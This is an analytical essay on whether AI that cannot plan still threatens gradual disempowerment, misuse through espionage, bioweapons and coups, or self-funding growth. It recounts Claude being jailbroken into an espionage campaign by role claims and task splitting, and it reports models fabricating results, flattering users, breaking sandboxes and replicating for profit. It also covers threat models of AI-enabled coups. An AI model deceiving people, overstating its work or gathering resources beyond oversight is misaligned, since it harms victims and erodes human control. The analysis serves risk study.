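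## Whether gradual disempowerment needs AI that can plan

In the takeover that Cotra fears, companies and governments come to depend on AI before any AI acts against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this dependence could be catastrophic even if no AI ever seizes control. They think steady improvements in AI could end in an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" over the economy, culture and the state.

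### The argument in five steps

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that these institutions can't run without human work and thought.
2. As AI improves, competition pushes firms, governments and media companies to use it in place of people.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. People may still vote and shop, but they can't put pressure on an institution by refusing to work for it.
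4. The losses reinforce one another. Those who gain economic power use it to influence politics and culture, and a changed culture alters how people vote and spend.
5. Eventually people have too little influence left to win any of it back.

The claim in step 1 is modest. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that these systems also produce wars and pollution, but says that, on the whole, people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

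No step in gradual disempowerment requires an AI to want the outcome or foresee it. For example, a company may replace its bookkeepers with software because the software costs less, and the software only has to keep the books. In the version that 80,000 Hours describes, the AI systems follow human directions and deceive nobody. Many of the jobs that AI would take over reward immediate results, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can pursue immediate results perfectly without a world model.

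Step 2 does require AI to be capable, however. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the scenario as AI becoming more capable than human experts in many connected fields. An AI without foresight may never reach that level in some of them. The skeptic's premise therefore affects this threat by limiting which jobs AI can take, even though the threat doesn't require the AI to have a plan of its own.

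### A state that no longer lives off wages

One of these losses can lead to the next. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits, and taxes both at 30%. The state collects 18 from wages and 12 from profits, so if everyone stopped working, it would lose at least three fifths of its revenue.

AI then triples the national income to 300. Wages stay at 60, and profits, most of them from AI, rise to 240. The state now collects 90, of which only 18 comes from wages. Nobody's pay has fallen and the state's revenue has tripled, but a general strike would threaten only a fifth of that revenue, as long as the machines kept running.

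Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems only do the jobs people bought them for. Suppose a government has to choose between retraining workers and giving data centres a tax break. It chooses the tax break because data centres bring in most of its revenue. Firms then automate more, wages provide an even smaller share of revenue, and the government has more reason to favour data centres the next year. Meanwhile, the owners of AI can afford more lobbyists and newspapers, and AI-made news and entertainment may change what voters ask for. Each decision can look sensible and bring benefits within a year.

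Voters could still break the cycle, because a change in tax revenue doesn't abolish elections. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although some other governments funded by oil pay little attention to their citizens. This is only partly reassuring, because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to work as nurses, soldiers and civil servants, and AI could end that dependence too.

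### The work that would stay with people

The main objection is that if AI can't make novel plans, people will still do the most important work, which is strategy, invention and command. Everything else would depend on that work, so the people who do it could demand a great deal in return.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a computer can invert a matrix far faster than any person, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Economists call tasks like these decisions weak links or bottlenecks. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines bottleneck work as work that must either expand without limit or become infinitely valuable if the economy is to keep growing without limit. Its possible examples include science, decision making, national security and policing. A skeptic would expect people to keep much of the science and decision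 making.

How much workers earn at a bottleneck depends on how easily the economy can replace one kind of work with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plentiful AI work can largely replace scarce human work. When it is below 1, the economy needs both, much as a taxi company needs both cars and drivers. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers workers' share of income if σ is above 1 and raises it if σ is below 1.

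An invented economy of 100 people shows how strong the effect can be. Ninety-five of them do routine work, five make plans, and each earns 1. Output is Y, routine work is R and planning is P, each set to 1 at the start. With σ at one half,

1/Y = 0.95/R + 0.05/P.

AI then learns the routine work and supplies more and more of it, while the five planners carry on as before.

| | Before AI | Routine work 19 times as plentiful | Routine work unlimited |
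|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of income paid for planning | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Pay of each planner | 1 | 100 | 400 |
| Pay of a person doing routine work | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |

Output can't rise above 2,000, however much routine work the machines do, because people still have to make the plans. In the last column, even the owners of the AI earn nothing, because what they sell is so plentiful that its price is zero.

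American history gives the objection some support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, workers lost only seven percentage points of total income to the owners of capital, whose share rose from 35% to 42%. The automation estimates are rough and come from questions put to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and warn that the numbers in their draft may change.

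### How much AI would have to take over

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with σ at 0.3. If people always keep 3% of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, as in the table. If machines end up doing every task, that share rises to 100%. In a middle case, the tasks left to people shrink towards zero but never reach it, and capital's share settles at about 36%.

In this model, automating 97% of tasks isn't enough to make workers' share of income vanish, because the outcome depends on the last few percent. Restrepo finds that workers' share falls to zero, but he assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that human labour persists, even with unlimited computing power, if machines can never do one essential physical task.

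If the skeptic's premise held forever and the economy couldn't grow without novel plans, planning would be another task of this kind. The objection would then hold for income, because workers as a group would keep their share of it and might end up with nearly all of it.

It is much harder to tell which future we are heading for. When Jones and Tonetti base their simulation on American business as a whole, the three futures look alike for the next 75 years. When they assume instead that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, full automation makes incomes explode around 2060. A society could therefore be on its way to full automation for decades without seeing it in its growth figures.

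Wages aren't a reliable warning either. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that further automation would raise wages but lower workers' share of income in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, including the United States. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in that share. Wages in the country in the budget example could have risen even as it came to depend less on its workers.

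A fall in the number of young people finding work in jobs that AI can partly do would not settle the matter either. Employers might be giving AI the simple tasks they once gave beginners, but they also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or when they hired too many people a few years earlier. Comparing young and experienced staff within the same firm rules out some of these explanations, but a hiring freeze hurts beginners most whatever its cause. Even a proven effect of AI would fit both sides of the dispute, because Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to replace people, and the bottleneck objection also implies that AI will take routine work while experienced workers become more valuable.

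Counts of firms that use AI are even less informative, because a firm that uses it to polish emails counts the same as one that has replaced its planning department with it.

### Bottlenecks that employ few people

In the last column of the table, workers receive all the income, but 95 of the 100 people get none of it. If all 100 could learn to plan, each would earn 400 and output would be 40,000. Workers' share of income is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many people have any bargaining power.

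Jones and Tonetti assume in their simulation that everyone is equally good at every task, so people who lose one kind of work can move to another. Restrepo allows people's skills to differ. If better software sets the pace of automation, he expects large but temporary gains for workers whose tasks AI can't yet do, and sudden losses for others.

The premise may protect only the few people whose work calls for new plans. Lawyers, managers and engineers spend much of their time on problems that closely resemble earlier ones. An army needs a few people to devise a new kind of campaign and many more to carry it out. Soldiers have sometimes restrained their rulers by refusing to fire on a crowd. If machines replaced the soldiers but not the generals, the generals would keep their bargaining power, but everyone else would lose an important protection.

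The result would differ from the one Kulveit and his co-authors describe, because some people would still be in charge. Whether it counts as the disempowerment of humanity depends on whose influence matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes measuring effective human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes that a score doesn't show how the influence is distributed. A country run by a few hundred people might score well above 0 even if nearly all of its citizens had no influence. Harm that such a group might deliberately cause with its power is a separate danger and belongs under misuse.

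Other bottlenecks could keep many more people influential. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include calming a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. These jobs depend more on skilled hands or another person's trust than on an unprecedented plan. They also employ millions of people, who could exert influence by striking.

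Restrepo doubts that the wish for human contact will protect much work. He asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". He grants that people may keep some of this work because replacing them would take too much computing power, but he expects wages for it to stop growing with the economy. How much work people keep therefore depends largely on how well robots learn to use their hands and how much people will pay for human company. The skeptic's premise is not directly about either of these.

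### Handing over plans that AI makes badly

The bottleneck objection depends on institutions keeping people wherever people do the job better. They might not, because a ministry that replaces its planning staff with AI saves their salaries this year and may not find out for ten years that the new plans are worse.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It argues that institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they hand decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, which makes it harder for them to challenge the AI's decisions and makes the next handover look more reasonable. In the end, people keep their votes and titles but have little power. This process doesn't require the AI to be good at the work it takes over.

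Economists can describe the same risk as a failure to check the work of AI agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify that work. If companies use more agents without more checking, they get "counterfeit utility", work that looks useful but isn't. Checking could be another bottleneck that gives people bargaining power, but only if somebody pays for it.

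The premise makes this kind of failure more likely. An agent that recombines familiar plans will do well in ordinary years, so its employer will have good reason to trust it. Its plans will fail when something unprecedented happens, and by then the people who could have made better ones may have retired or lost the skill.

Competition should correct some of this. A firm with bad plans loses customers to competitors that kept their planners, if any did. Governments face weaker competition and can survive years of poor planning, so the argument is more convincing for them than for firms.

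One of the examples of gradual disempowerment that 80,000 Hours gives conflicts with the premise. In it, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had a far better business strategy. If the premise is true, the board will often be right when the situation is new. In another example, government officials find that they don't understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change them. This could still happen if the premise is true, because the systems only have to be complicated and already in use.

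### What users hand to a chatbot

Private conversations provide the best evidence that people hand over judgement without any AI planning it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and the other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

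The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "severe" counts as a match even if the human chose "moderate".

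Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

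In some of the severe cases, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and sent them almost word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had already acted against their own values, and in 0.048% they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They regard these figures as lower bounds because people seldom return to tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice.

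They also examined conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate. Risky conversations became more common, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the increase may only reflect a change in who sent in ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation.

This last result suggests how the problem could grow without either side foreseeing it. Companies train their chatbots on people's preferences, so if users like a chatbot that agrees with them and makes decisions for them, training can strengthen that behaviour until it is a learned habit. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

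Gradual disempowerment may depend more on an AI's repeated contact with people than on its intelligence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence over what happens as its user stops second-guessing it, and concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence rather than intelligence. A developer who checks before launch that no single answer can do much harm will miss this risk, because the user's trust grows with later answers.

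A man who lets Claude write his love letters has lost some control over his own life, but his employer and his government need him as much as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between losses like his and gradual disempowerment. In their account, people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI that works alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects the users' values poorly, the economy and culture will drift away from what people want. The study doesn't test this, and the low rates it found in software suggest that the problem is smallest in the kind of work where people use Claude most.

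### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the scenario underestimates people. He criticises Kulveit and his co-authors for counting only feedback that makes the problem worse. He says they describe a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas many past movements changed how people used a new technology. Citing a historian of warfare, he argues that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them.

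Even expectations can change the outcome. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Likewise, people who fear losing their influence could defend it years before AI was able to take it away. Jedlička expects conflicts that might stop, reverse or redirect gradual disempowerment, though he doesn't promise a good outcome. His historical cases illustrate recurring patterns, but he doesn't claim that AI will repeat any of them.

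The skeptic's criticism is strongest against the claim that the loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If his premise holds, only people could invent a new strategy for regaining it, and the machines couldn't anticipate what they would do. But those trying to regain influence would still face other people who profit from the new arrangement and can plan just as well.

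Resistance is also most effective early, when wages may be rising and few people see a reason to resist. In the budget example, a general strike threatens at least three fifths of the state's revenue before AI arrives and a fifth afterwards.

Some people expect advanced AI to help with these problems, and 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons for not treating gradual disempowerment as urgent. Someone who accepts the skeptic's premise can't rely on that help, because a society that wanted to keep its citizens influential would have to choose among untried taxes, voting rules and forms of ownership, and this AI couldn't predict their effects.

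## What remains of misuse when people supply the plan

Unlike gradual disempowerment, misuse starts with someone who intends harm, and that person can supply the foresight. She chooses the target, guesses how her victims and the police will react, and decides when to strike. The AI supplies speed, skills she never learned, and as many copies of itself as she can pay for. Similarly, a general who can't fly can plan an air raid for his pilots to carry out.

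How much the skeptic's premise protects people from her depends on what she is missing.

- *The plan is known, and she lacks only the skill.* She wants to repeat a kind of fraud, break-in or attack that others have carried out before.
- *The plan is new, and she made it herself.* She has thought of something nobody has tried and wants help with the steps.
- *The plan would have to be new, and she can't make it.* She knows what result she wants but has no workable idea of how to get it, so the AI would have to find one.

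The premise rules out only attackers who need a new plan and can't make one themselves. An attacker can reuse a known plan, which earlier attempts have shown can work, or invent one and predict its consequences herself, well or badly. Real attacks often combine the two, because even a known type of fraud has to be adapted to a new bank.

### An espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work

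In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

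People chose the targets, built the software that ran the campaign, and got Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The software gave Claude its work in small pieces that each looked legitimate. After that, people mainly stepped in to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, to approve the use of stolen passwords, and to decide which data to take.

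Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

These figures show who did the work, but not who supplied the plan. Anthropic based its estimate on the number and pace of the requests, so a thousand routine probes count for more than the one decision to attack a ministry. The report also does not make clear how much of the sequence Claude worked out. It describes Claude dividing complex attacks into tasks for other copies of itself, but also describes the surrounding software tracking each attack and moving it from one phase to the next. If the software determined most of the sequence, its human programmers had supplied much of the plan in advance.

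The plan wasn't especially new either. The group mostly used standard security-testing programs that anyone can download, and Anthropic concluded that its strength came from combining them. But the speed and scale of the operation would once have required teams of experienced hackers.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported having passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This weakness differs from a lack of foresight, because even an excellent planner will fail if she relies on false reports.

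The account warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude and benefits from looking technically advanced and vigilant. Its report doesn't name the victims or include technical traces that would let another company check the account. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed human work done elsewhere. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, is slightly more careful than Anthropic about who was responsible and describes the group as "likely" linked to China.

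The human approvals may also have reflected the operators' caution more than Claude's limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone choosing the target or approving the attack. Models have become better at finding weaknesses in software. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in the company's own test. Finding such flaws takes little foresight, and the same skill helps defenders. An engineer at Mozilla said each round of work with Claude had left fewer bugs to find in Firefox.

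### What a chatbot adds to a beginner's skill

Computer crime suits an AI well because the work is done on a computer. Making a biological weapon also takes work in a laboratory, and someone with a published method may still lack the skill to follow it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much language models help with such work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

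The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the participants worked with a harmless virus. They knew the goals but had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked.

The main result was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without them (6.6%). We can learn almost nothing from a difference of one person, and the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to succeed. They later calculated that, for the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

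They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial. It suggests that access to a model makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

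The trial offers some reassurance about misuse, but it doesn't support the skeptic's premise. The participants were following methods others had already developed, so they didn't need a model that could predict the results of an untried plan. They struggled with the manual work and with the models' wrong answers. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners know too little to recognise such mistakes. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it.

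These obstacles could shrink even if the premise stays true, because a model doesn't need foresight to give better answers and clearer demonstrations. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the participants' task was easier than an attacker's would be in one respect, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials.

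### Known weapons and novel ones

Before it releases a model, Anthropic assesses how much the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, and the distinction closely matches the skeptic's premise.

A model crosses CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon from design to use.

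| Model | Date of assessment | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but close |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

The table lists the threshold for known weapons as "treated as crossed" because Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that the models cross it. Anthropic applies the corresponding safeguards anyway, including filters that block dangerous requests.

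Anthropic's reasons for the other result resemble the skeptic's argument. In September, the company wrote that Mythos 5.1 "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge" but rarely produced anything its reviewers considered new, which fits the skeptic's picture of an agent that only recombines what it has learned. It also found that the model judged strategy poorly and overlooked how errors add up over a long project, which fits the weak reading of the premise.

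*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an October 2026 War on the Rocks article by a researcher who uses AI in bioengineering, makes a similar distinction. It argues that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent new ones "from whole cloth".

The match is imperfect, because having new ideas and predicting their results are different abilities. Someone can be good at judging which designs will work without being able to come up with a new one. Experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic in June listed "sound prediction of biological and physical outcomes" among its strengths. In another test, models studied unpublished measurements of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, then designed new sequences and predicted how well others would perform. The best models did about as well as the top American job candidates who had taken the same test. These results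 are hard to reconcile with the claim that language-model agents can't predict the effects of anything untried, though the models could write and run their own prediction software.

Planning a whole project seems to be harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a trial in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project by itself. It had to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice. In one attempt it gave up part of the goal and produced 17 designs, and in the other it produced none and went silent for the last eight hours. Three runs are too few to establish much about either model, but they suggest that the ability to manage a long project can vary greatly between models with similar scores on shorter tests.

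The findings on novel weapons also depend on the judgement of a few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold. But it notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry, and it criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check the result. It also suggests that the RNA test understates what the model can do, because it estimates that people got two to ten times as many resources as the model.

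In June, the conclusion also depended on the wording of the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies, reports that an earlier version referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification. It judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-funded expert teams developing a new biological weapon and materially improve their chances. If ConductAtlas describes the old wording correctly, Mythos 5 might have crossed the earlier threshold.

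This matters for attackers who have a new plan of their own. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with little training, and the threshold for novel weapons concerns replacing a specialist the team lacks. Neither fully covers experts who already have a dangerous idea and want to finish sooner. The skeptic's premise doesn't apply to them either, because they predict the consequences themselves.

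Such experts exist. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). War on the Rocks mentions five cases in which users hid their country while asking for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Their intentions remain uncertain, since research on defences can involve similar questions.

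Anthropic restricts advanced biology research on its strongest models, which is more than its thresholds require. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most of this work and passes the requests to the weaker Opus 5, and that approved organisations can apply for full access.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

A small group that wanted to seize a country would need less help making a plan than finding enough people to carry it out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

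Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the state, and any of these people can refuse, resign or warn somebody. If AI systems did this work, a leader could rule without their consent. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI companies are the most likely to try this, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

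They identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey only one leader. Someone building the systems might give them a secret loyalty that others would find hard to detect. Or only a few people might have access to the most capable AI.

A plot with fewer accomplices is more likely to stay secret. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of revealing the plot, the chance that 20 accomplices all keep the secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With three accomplices, it is about 86%.

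The skeptic's premise weakens one part of this argument. The summary *AI-enabled coups* focuses on AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons development, hacking and strategic planning. If AI can't make new strategic plans, the plotters have to make their own. In the example, they might need the three accomplices as planners, while a plotter whose AI could plan might need nobody. Replacing the other 17 people with AI would still raise the chance of keeping the secret from 36% to 86%, compared with 100% if AI replaced the planners too.

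How much planning the plotters have to do depends on the kind of coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three kinds.

In a military coup, plotters turn existing armed forces against the government. They can study many earlier coups, but they must still choose the moment and predict how loyal units and the public will respond. They usually get only one chance. With an automated army, they would not have to win over thousands of soldiers, and the machines would only need to follow orders.

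A private group could instead build its own armed force and control it with AI. This would take more foresight, because the group would have to assemble factories and weapons without provoking the government to stop it, and would have few examples to copy. Under the premise, people would have to do all that planning.

An elected leader could also dismantle the courts, the press and other checks on power from within. This route requires the least foresight because many leaders have taken it before, and a leader who meets too much resistance at one step can usually retreat and try another. AI could help with surveillance or replace officials who refuse to cooperate, and neither requires a new plan.

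The premise would therefore make a coup harder for the head of an AI company than for a head of state, who already has generals and political advisers to plan it.

If AI systems can't plan a takeover for themselves, they could also be a safer tool for human plotters. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argues that anyone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with the seizure, which makes it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to keep the power. That risk might deter a careful plotter from using AI that can plan its own takeover.

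On the other hand, he couldn't be sure how the machines would behave during the coup. It might put them in a situation unlike anything in their training, such as facing a crowd led by the leader's own former ministers, and learned habits are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Human soldiers are unpredictable too, but an officer who understands what the plotters are trying to achieve can improvise when the orders no longer fit.

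### How far human planners limit misuse

A person who supplies all the foresight has only so many hours in a day. If people must do a share h of the work in each attack, one person can keep at most

1 / h

attacks going at once. Anthropic put the human share of the effort in the espionage campaign at 10% to 20%. If effort corresponds roughly to time, one operator could run between five and ten attacks. The two examples in the report give a higher limit of more than 20, but they leave out the time it took to choose targets.

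An AI that could also do the planning would remove this limit, and the number of attacks would then depend on how much computing power someone could buy. So the premise restricts misuse, but ten attacks per operator is still far more than one, and a state can hire more operators. Attackers also don't have to make every decision themselves, because an agent could learn from past approvals which requests its operators usually accept.

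The premise also limits how many people can attempt a new kind of attack. Suppose that 1,000 people want to cause a disaster, that one in ten of them has the necessary skill, that one in twenty could make a workable new plan, and that the two abilities are independent. The table shows how many of them could carry out an attack.

| | Without AI | AI supplies the skill | AI supplies the skill and the plan |
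|---|---|---|---|
| Known plan | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New plan | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the premise is true, the scenario in the last column can't happen. That makes no difference to attacks with a known plan. For new kinds of attack, it keeps the number at 50 instead of 1,000, which is still ten times the number without AI.

The middle column assumes that AI gives everyone the skill, but the biology trial suggests that AI in 2025 fell far short of that. Hong and colleagues pooled the three core tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.3 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A 1.3-fold increase would raise the 100 people in the first row to about 130. For laboratory work, lack of practical skill may therefore have offered more protection than lack of foresight.

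Human planners also make mistakes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill. An AI without foresight might not catch such a group's errors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tends to accept a user's view of a problem, offers overly optimistic plans, and corrects them only when challenged. A planner who doesn't know what to challenge could therefore become more confident without becoming more capable.

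But an attacker who misjudges how far an attack will spread may do much more harm than she intended. In 2017, malicious software that Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. An AI that can't predict this kind of spread won't warn the attacker about it.

"Largely unaffected" is therefore a fair description of misuse with known plans, but too strong for misuse in general. The premise gives the most protection against isolated or incompetent attackers, who have nobody else to plan for them, and the least against states, which employ professional planners and have other ways to get a restricted model. Anthropic judged in June that a determined, sophisticated state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

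## Whether AI without foresight can slowly gather money, computing power and influence

A stolen model still has to run on computers that somebody pays for. An AI that earned its own money could keep itself running without the support of a state, a company or a criminal. It could grow for years without doing anything that looked like an attack. If new plans require simulating their consequences, an AI without foresight couldn't plan its own rise and would have to get rich by trying many things and repeating whatever worked.

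### Earning, copying and keeping what works

An agent does paid work, such as selling goods or writing software, and spends part of the income on computing power to run copies of itself. The copies try slightly different kinds of work. Those that lose money stop running when they can't pay for their computers, while profitable ones pay for more copies that do the same work.

This loop doesn't require prediction. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way, because those that happen to survive the drug multiply.

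Suppose 100 copies of an AI without foresight start with $100 each, and each tries a different small business. Ninety lose everything and ten triple their money, so the total shrinks from $10,000 to $3,000. In the next round, every copy imitates one of the ten. If those businesses keep tripling their money, the total reaches $9,000 after the second round and $27,000 after the third. Some of the ten may only have been lucky, but further rounds would expose most of them. The copies lost $7,000 finding out which businesses work, and an agent with foresight might have predicted some of those results.

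Feedback and selection can replace foresight here because the steps are small, results come quickly and failures are cheap. If each business cost $10,000 to start, the agents could afford only one attempt, with a 90% chance of failing. If a business took ten years to show a profit, three rounds would take 30 years. If one of the 90 failures led a bank to freeze every account, the ten good businesses would lose their money too. As long as none of this happens, the agents can get by on pursuing immediate results, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can do this perfectly without a world model.

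### From $10,000 to $10 billion

If an agent's money doubles every six months, $10,000 grows to

$10,000 × 2²⁰ ≈ $10.5 billion

after 20 doublings, or ten years. The last column of the table is a guess at who would have a reason to ask questions at each size.

| Years | Doublings | Money | Who might ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10,000 | The bank that opens the account |
| 2.5 | 5 | $320,000 | Tax officials |
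| 5 | 10 | $10 million | Suppliers of computing power |
| 7.5 | 15 | $330 million | Competitors and financial regulators |
| 10 | 20 | $10.5 billion | National governments |

Few businesses have grown this fast for long. Doubling every six months means quadrupling every year, whereas the value of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, has grown by about 20% a year over six decades. At that rate, $10,000 becomes about $62,000 in ten years. A tiny business can sometimes double in six months by finding a few more customers, but each later doubling takes as many new customers as the business already has. If doubling took a year, the agent would have $10 million after ten years, a thousandth of the original figure.

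Most of the money also comes late, with half of the $10.5 billion arriving in the last six months. For the first five years the agent is no richer than a successful small firm, so people would have years to notice it before it had much power.

Once they did, the loop would work less well. An investigation could take everything the agent owned, so failures would no longer be minor. The agent might not need a new plan at first, because it could copy the shell companies, bribes and lobbying that people have long used to protect their money. But investigators know these methods too and can change their approach when it fails. Drug cartels have hidden billions of dollars from the police, but they had people to plan for them. An agent with only learned habits would probably pass routine checks but fail against investigators looking specifically for it.

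If so, an AI without foresight could slowly accumulate resources only until it has enough that somebody seriously tries to stop it. Nobody knows how much that is, but it might be a few million dollars for an agent that commits fraud and much more for one whose customers are happy.

An agent could also avoid attention by staying small. If the authorities closed every operation that grew beyond $10 million, the survivors would be those that stopped growing in time, even if no agent had worked out why that helped. A thousand such operations could together own up to $10 billion. But because copies of an agent share its habits, investigators who found one could probably find the rest. The copies would also need a joint plan that nobody had tried before to use all that money for a single purpose, such as buying control of an industry.

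### Copies that pay their own way

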